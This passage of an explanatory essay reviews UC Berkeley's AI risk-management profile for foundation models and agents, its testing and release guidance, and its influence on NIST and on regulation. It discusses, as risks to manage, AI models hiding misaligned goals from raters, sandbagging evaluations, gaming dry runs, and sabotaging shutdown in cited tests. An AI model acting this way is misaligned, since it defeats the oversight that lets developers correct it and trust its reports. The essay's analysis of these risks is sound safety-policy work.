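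The list also includes situational awareness. Some of these factors matter before anyone outside the company uses the model, because a model could escape during a test. Release is therefore too late to start considering loss of control.

Barrett and colleagues say the potential impact is usually greater when more factors are present, particularly if they could interact unpredictably. The company's model writes code, has access to the web and might learn to deceive. If it pursued the wrong goal but couldn't deceive anyone, its developers would probably notice. With all of these abilities, it might hide what it was doing and would have more ways to cause harm.

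This improves somewhat on the 2022 scale, which could rate nearly every foundation model "high". A developer can now count how many of the factors each model has, but a model with six isn't necessarily three times as dangerous as a model with two, since one factor may matter far more than several others together. The group said it might add a scoring system in a future version.

### Testing while the model grows

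The 2022 paper had suggested that developers at most triple computing power in one step. The profile includes this in its guidance for frontier models, the most advanced foundation models (Manage 1.3). If the company wants to use 100 times as much computing power as it did for its last model, it would stop to test at 3, 9, 27 and 81 times. Barrett and colleagues argue that unexpected abilities often appear in partial form in smaller models, when they are easier to address. They also suggest limiting what a system can access. The company might let its model read web pages but not fill in forms on them.

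Thorough testing at every stage takes a lot of time. The profile quotes an estimate by Anthropic that experts may need to spend more than 100 hours with a model to learn what it can do in a single field. In *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024), Barrett, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy, Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman propose a way to decide when that effort is necessary. The paper is about "dual-use" abilities, which have legitimate uses but could also help someone carry out an attack.

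A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a developer can run cheaply and often. But a public benchmark on a dangerous subject has to leave out sensitive details, so it gives only a rough measure of the danger. Experts can examine those details in private, but this costs much more. Barrett and his coauthors therefore recommend running benchmarks frequently during development and following up a high score with expert red-teaming. If the company's model scored low at 3 and 9 times the old computing power and then much higher at 27 times, the company would bring in the experts before going on to 81 times.

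The method works only if benchmark scores are a good guide to what the experts would find. Barrett and his co-authors expected the two to be correlated and proposed checking this by running both kinds of test on a range of models. A developer could also invalidate the scores, deliberately or by accident, by including the benchmark's answers in the training data.

Scoring a dangerous model too low is a more serious mistake than scoring a harmless one too high, because the dangerous model could reach the public without an expert test, whereas the company would only pay for an unnecessary test of the harmless one. A low score is therefore a reasonable basis for postponing red-teaming during development, but a poor reason to skip it before release. The profile includes red-teaming in the minimum steps for all its users.

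Expert testing can also fail if testers have too little time or lack the tools that real users will attach to the model. Barrett and colleagues warn that shallow testing can create a false sense of assurance. They ask developers to give red teams an early version of the model and then test the final version again, because later training can introduce new abilities and weaknesses. They also recommend independent testers. These measures don't fully solve the problem of a model that underperforms on purpose, since more testing may only produce more misleading results.

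### Keeping risks that nobody can measure

Like the 2022 paper, the profile tells developers not to drop a risk just because they cannot measure it. Measure 1.1 of the AI RMF already asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Barrett and colleagues go further under Measure 3.2 and ask developers to keep tracking those risks, for example in a risk register, even if they can only describe them in words.

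One example in the profile is a hidden failure of alignment training. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and a model might learn to behave well in front of the raters without having the goals its developers want. Researchers could in principle check for this by studying the model's internal workings, but Barrett and colleagues considered the available methods insufficient. They therefore recommend that developers record the possibility in their risk registers and revisit it as methods improve.

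Tracking continues after release. The company watches how people use its model and searches publications and online forums for uses its own testers did not think of. If it learns something important about the model's abilities, it should repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards.

### The decision to go ahead

All of this informs Manage 1.1, the decision whether development or deployment should proceed. The company makes that decision before each major stage or investment, including large training runs and release. It compares its findings with the limits it set under Map 1.5 and checks again whether the model has the wrong objectives or could lead to a catastrophe.

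Suppose the experts find, at 27 times the old computing power, that the model exceeds the company's limit for hacking. The company could add safeguards and have the experts try to defeat them. If the experts succeed, the company should stop until it has better safeguards. If they fail, it might continue to the next stage and test again. The profile asks the company to record the options it considered and the reasons for its choice.

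Who takes part in this decision matters because the researchers who built the model may be too optimistic about it. Barrett and colleagues suggest an arrangement auditors call three lines of defence. The first line is the research team, which reports to the chief executive. The second and third are a risk team and an internal audit team, which report to the board so that they can raise objections the chief executive would prefer to ignore.

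Measured results are easy to use in such a decision, but it is less clear how much weight the company should give to the unmeasured risks in its register. The profile tells developers not to ignore these risks but, except in cases such as the dangerous agent, does not tell them when one should outweigh a good test result. A company could therefore track a possible alignment failure for years while approving each new model.

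If the company goes ahead, it should tell users, application builders and others about the main risks (Govern 4.2). It usually does this in a system card, a public document about a system's abilities, limits and tests. It can share sensitive details with auditors only. It should also prepare an emergency shutdown procedure, which may include a direct line to the operator of the data centre where the model runs.

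### Publishing a model's weights

The company still wants to let people download its model, which means publishing the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. The company can block a user or withdraw the model while it keeps the weights on its servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or shut down the systems that others build with them. Barrett and colleagues add that direct access to the weights makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

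Under Manage 2.4, developers of models at or near the frontier should release those models in stages. A developer should first offer the model through its own servers and watch what happens. It should publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a "sufficient time period" and it has enough confidence in its safeguards. The profile does not specify how long that period is, but the most capable models should have the longest and deepest evaluations.

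Measure 1.1 asks developers who plan to publish a model's weights to let red teams retrain the model and check whether its safeguards still work, because a trial on the company's servers can't show what people will do once they can change the model. Developers may also judge whether a model is near the frontier by comparing it with models whose weights are public. A model could be well behind the best commercial systems and still need a staged release because it would be the most capable one that anyone can download.

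Open weights let more people use and examine a model, and outside researchers may find problems that its developer missed. Barrett and colleagues accept that openness has great value, but argue that developers can keep many of the benefits without publishing the weights of their largest models. A developer can instead document a model thoroughly, give outsiders access through its servers, or publish the weights of smaller, less capable models.

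This reply is more convincing for ordinary use than for independent scrutiny. The profile notes that some evaluations need deeper access. A company can give selected auditors that access without publishing anything, but then it chooses who scrutinizes it. Researchers can study a smaller open model freely, but may learn little about abilities that only the largest models have. Barrett and colleagues are still right that a company can't reverse a decision to publish its weights, whereas one that has kept them private can publish them later.

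Barrett and his coauthors do not propose a ban, although they say that enough confidence would be especially hard to establish for the largest models. Their real-world example of a staged release is Grok-1, which xAI first offered as a service and later published. They say they do not know what safety testing xAI did before publishing the weights, so the order of the two releases does not show that the company followed the rest of the guidance.

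## Has the work changed standards or developers' practice, and what are the objections?

Barrett and colleagues faced the same lack of information as with Grok-1 when they tried out the profile on models that other companies had already released.

### Trials on released models

In 2023 the group applied a draft of the profile to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They rated how well each developer fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" if they found too little information. An appendix to Version 1.0 gives their reasons. For Version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer foundation models and published the results in a separate document.

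In Tech Policy Press, they acknowledge that they used only public information about the first four models and applied the guidance after the fact, whereas a developer would apply it while building the model. The trials do show that the steps are specific enough for an outsider to rate a real company against them. The "unclear" rating is also useful because it shows where public information is insufficient.

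But the trials are not evidence that anyone adopted the profile. The first four models came out before Version 1.0, and the group had based some of its advice on what leading developers were already doing. If OpenAI scored well on listing misuses, for example, that would reflect its own practice since GPT-2.

Low and unclear ratings are also hard to interpret, since some steps leave more public evidence than others. Companies often describe their red-teaming in system cards, but a risk register or the minutes of a release approval meeting would normally stay private. A developer could rate highly on testing even if nobody outside the company knows whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. A better trial would follow a developer that used the profile during training and let outsiders compare its records with its decisions.

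### What NIST took up

The clearest evidence of influence comes from NIST, because the Berkeley group made its requests in writing. The table compares six requests from UC Berkeley's September 2022 comments with the finished AI RMF and *Map*, NIST's current Playbook page for the Map function.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| List the 2022 guidance paper under Map 5.1 | NIST lists it |
| List the paper under Map 1.1 | NIST does not list it |
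| Add a question under Map 1.1 about harmful behaviour that a system's objectives might encourage | NIST did not add it |
| Widen Measure 1.1 from "the most significant risks" to all identified risks | Partly: it covers all the risks found under Map, "starting with the most significant" |
| Widen Manage 1.3 in the same way | No: it covers risks "deemed high priority" |
| Keep the passage on stopping work when catastrophic risks are present | NIST kept it, but changed "mitigated" to "managed" |

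NIST cites the paper under Map 5.1 as one of five references, alongside a report on AI in medicine and a database of AI incidents. NIST's four suggested actions there do not include the paper's five-level impact scale. Organisations can choose their own scale, and NIST mentions a simple red-amber-green rating as one possibility.

The other two successes are weaker evidence. NIST had already written the passage on stopping work when the group asked the agency to keep it, and other commenters may also have objected to the narrower wording of Measure 1.1.

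Some of NIST's other advice resembles the Berkeley work but does not cite it. NIST advises organisations to document a system's connections to financial markets and critical infrastructure (Map 2.2) and check for unplanned abilities (Map 2.3). It also says they may consider a "no-go" decision if the risks are too difficult to map (Map 1.5). These ideas were not unique to Berkeley, and the group praised NIST in its 2022 comments for already discussing unplanned abilities in NIST's second draft.

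Even a citation in the Playbook does not show that a company has changed its practices. NIST says that the Playbook is not a checklist and that its suggestions are voluntary. NIST is also revising the AI RMF and will update the Playbook afterwards, so the citation might be removed.

### Evidence from developers

Similarities with later documents are harder to interpret because the Berkeley group borrowed from some of them. Barrett and colleagues added actions from NIST's 2024 generative AI profile to Version 1.1 and matched their advice to the EU AI Act and to a set of company pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of testing models as they grow. If their profile agrees with one of these documents, the document may have influenced the profile. A recommendation shared with the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose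 AI would not show where the code's drafters got it, either.

Developers have also written their own guidance in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts twelve major developers that have published one. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum calls these frameworks a "novel risk management instrument" and says that their testing processes differ significantly from those for other AI. Barrett and colleagues did nearly the opposite by fitting catastrophic risk into procedures that organisations already had. A company could follow much of the same advice and still regard its framework as separate from the AI RMF.

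The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists Version 1.0, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*. Users can describe their experience with the profile there, but the entry contains no use cases. This is only weak evidence against adoption, since companies have little reason to submit one. The listing is not evidence of adoption either, because the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue.

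### Three recommendations to regulators

In October 2023 Barrett presented three recommendations for regulating large, highly capable models. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards* describes a brief in which Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke made the same recommendations to US and EU policymakers:

1. Developers should have to follow appropriate risk-management standards and guidance.
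2. Models should undergo enough evaluation before release to identify and reduce risks of severe harm. This includes models with downloadable weights.
3. Regulators should provide sufficient oversight, with penalties for developers that don't comply.

The third recommendation deals with the main weakness of voluntary guidance, which is that a developer that ignores it faces no certain penalty. The group hoped that courts and insurers might eventually give its advice some force. In Tech Policy Press, Barrett and colleagues point to the leadership crisis at OpenAI in late 2023 as a sign of how fragile commitments are when they depend on executives' support. A company that follows all nine steps could drop them under a new chief executive.

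Government policy can change quickly too. The same article welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI, which had given NIST more work on standards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month Version 1.1 came out. Barrett and colleagues had also called for federal legislation, which is harder to undo, and mentioned two 2023 bills that relied on standards.

In Europe, several governments were then trying to weaken or remove the AI Act's provisions on foundation models. The final Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", with a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training. Many other experts had opposed leaving these models out, so the result does not show that the Berkeley brief had any influence.

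Making the Berkeley profile compulsory would also require more exact wording. A regulator could easily check whether a developer had named someone responsible for a risk, but it would have trouble penalising a developer for publishing weights before the profile's undefined "sufficient time period" had passed. The second recommendation would likewise require someone to decide how much evaluation is enough.

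### AI agents and a new US standard

Version 1.1 left AI agents for later versions. In February 2026 CLTC published a separate profile for them, written by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues, not including Barrett. The new profile also builds on the AI RMF, but covers systems that can plan, use tools and delegate work to other agents.

According to PPC Land, the paper sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. More autonomous agents need stronger oversight, including detailed logs and an emergency shutdown. The paper also advises developers to test agents together, because agents that are safe separately can cause harm when they interact. For instance, one agent might invent a fact that others then rely on. If developers cannot see an agent's reasoning well enough, they should treat the agent as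 untrusted and confine it with strict external limits.

The paper acknowledges that managing agents takes more resources than managing other general-purpose AI, and that competition may lead companies to spend less on safety. This is another reason for the penalties Barrett and colleagues had recommended, since a careful company bears costs that its competitors can avoid.

In June 2026 ANSI announced that INCITS, a committee that develops information technology standards, would draft a framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI, covering the whole risk-management process. The announcement mentions advanced cybersecurity and biological threats, whereas the Berkeley profile also covers discrimination, human rights and damage to democracy. A national standard could therefore address only some of the group's concerns.

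The organisers planned a July panel on the project, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and CLTC and the Frontier Model Forum's director as moderator. CLTC's place on the panel does not show what the committee will take from the Berkeley profile, and in June there was no finished document to compare with it.

### Is it too early for a standard?

One objection to this work is that nobody yet knows the best way to manage these risks. Barrett and colleagues describe best practice as "relatively nascent". A poor standard could encourage companies to spend money on weak tests and let them call a model safe because they had followed the rules.

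*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) strongly supports this objection. Ziosi and colleagues find a lack of stable scientific consensus, and say that some emerging safety practices conflict with established risk management or may even undermine it. They list the Berkeley profile among several independent proposals for managing frontier AI risks, and warn that such efforts may rest on mistaken assumptions about the state of the field. Two of the paper's many authors, Madkour and Newman, also worked on Version 1.1, so people involved in the Berkeley work accept much of this criticism.

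The paper also contains part of a reply. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three categories: researchers do not agree on what works, new practices do not fit established risk management, or developers fail to implement something that experts already agree on. More research is the obvious response to the first, but waiting for it would not help with the third, where a standard could help immediately.

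Barrett's answer in the 2023 slides was to keep the main principles, such as preventing substantial risks of severe harm, constant and to update the methods as evidence improves. He also advised developers to avoid safeguards that depend heavily on anything they cannot yet assess. This is reasonable advice for a company deciding what to do now, but it is harder to turn into law because a company needs to know which version of the methods a regulator will apply.

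The objection is therefore strongest against fixed pass marks for uncertain tests. It is fairly weak against rules on responsibility and record-keeping, because a developer can record who approved a model, and why, without a reliable test for deception. The objection applies more strongly to Barrett's second recommendation, because compulsory evaluations protect the public only if they can detect the dangers.

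### Do the controls need the AI's cooperation?

In March 2026 Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* raised a more specific objection to the profile for agents, arguing that several of its controls assume away the problem they are supposed to solve. The article calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but criticises how it handles human oversight, shutdown and permissions.

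The CLTC authors suggest that a person should review an agent's work after a set time or number of tool calls, or when the agent receives a request outside its agreed tasks. If a company set the limit at fifty calls and the agent sent a large payment on the third, the review would come too late. The Stanford article proposes requiring approval before any action above a set level of risk.

On shutdown, the article notes that CLTC itself cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 cases. An agent does not have to want to survive to do this, because shutdown is an obstacle whenever it can finish its task only by staying on. It may also have passed work to other agents, which could continue after it stops. The article's third complaint is that fixed permissions do not suit agents whose tasks change as they work.

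Some of this criticism is overstated. According to PPC Land, the CLTC authors also recommend checking an agent's plans before it carries them out and requiring human approval before it communicates with outsiders. Both controls apply before the agent acts, as the Stanford article calls for. The article also promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls, some of which face the same difficulty. One is a dry run that compares what an agent intends to do with what it is allowed to do, but an agent that recognised the dry run could behave well in it and differently afterwards.

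The criticism applies less to most of the controls in Version 1.1, because they do not rely on the model behaving well. A developer can decline to train a model, increase computing power in small steps or keep the weights on its own servers. Barrett and colleagues also suggest blocking all access by default and permitting only what a system needs. Such limits could still fail if the model found a way around them.

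The testing in Version 1.1 is more vulnerable because a model that underperforms on purpose could pass at every stage of training. Testing smaller versions first might help, since they may be less able to recognise a test. But developers are supposed to use the results to decide whether to continue, so misleading results could also distort that decision.
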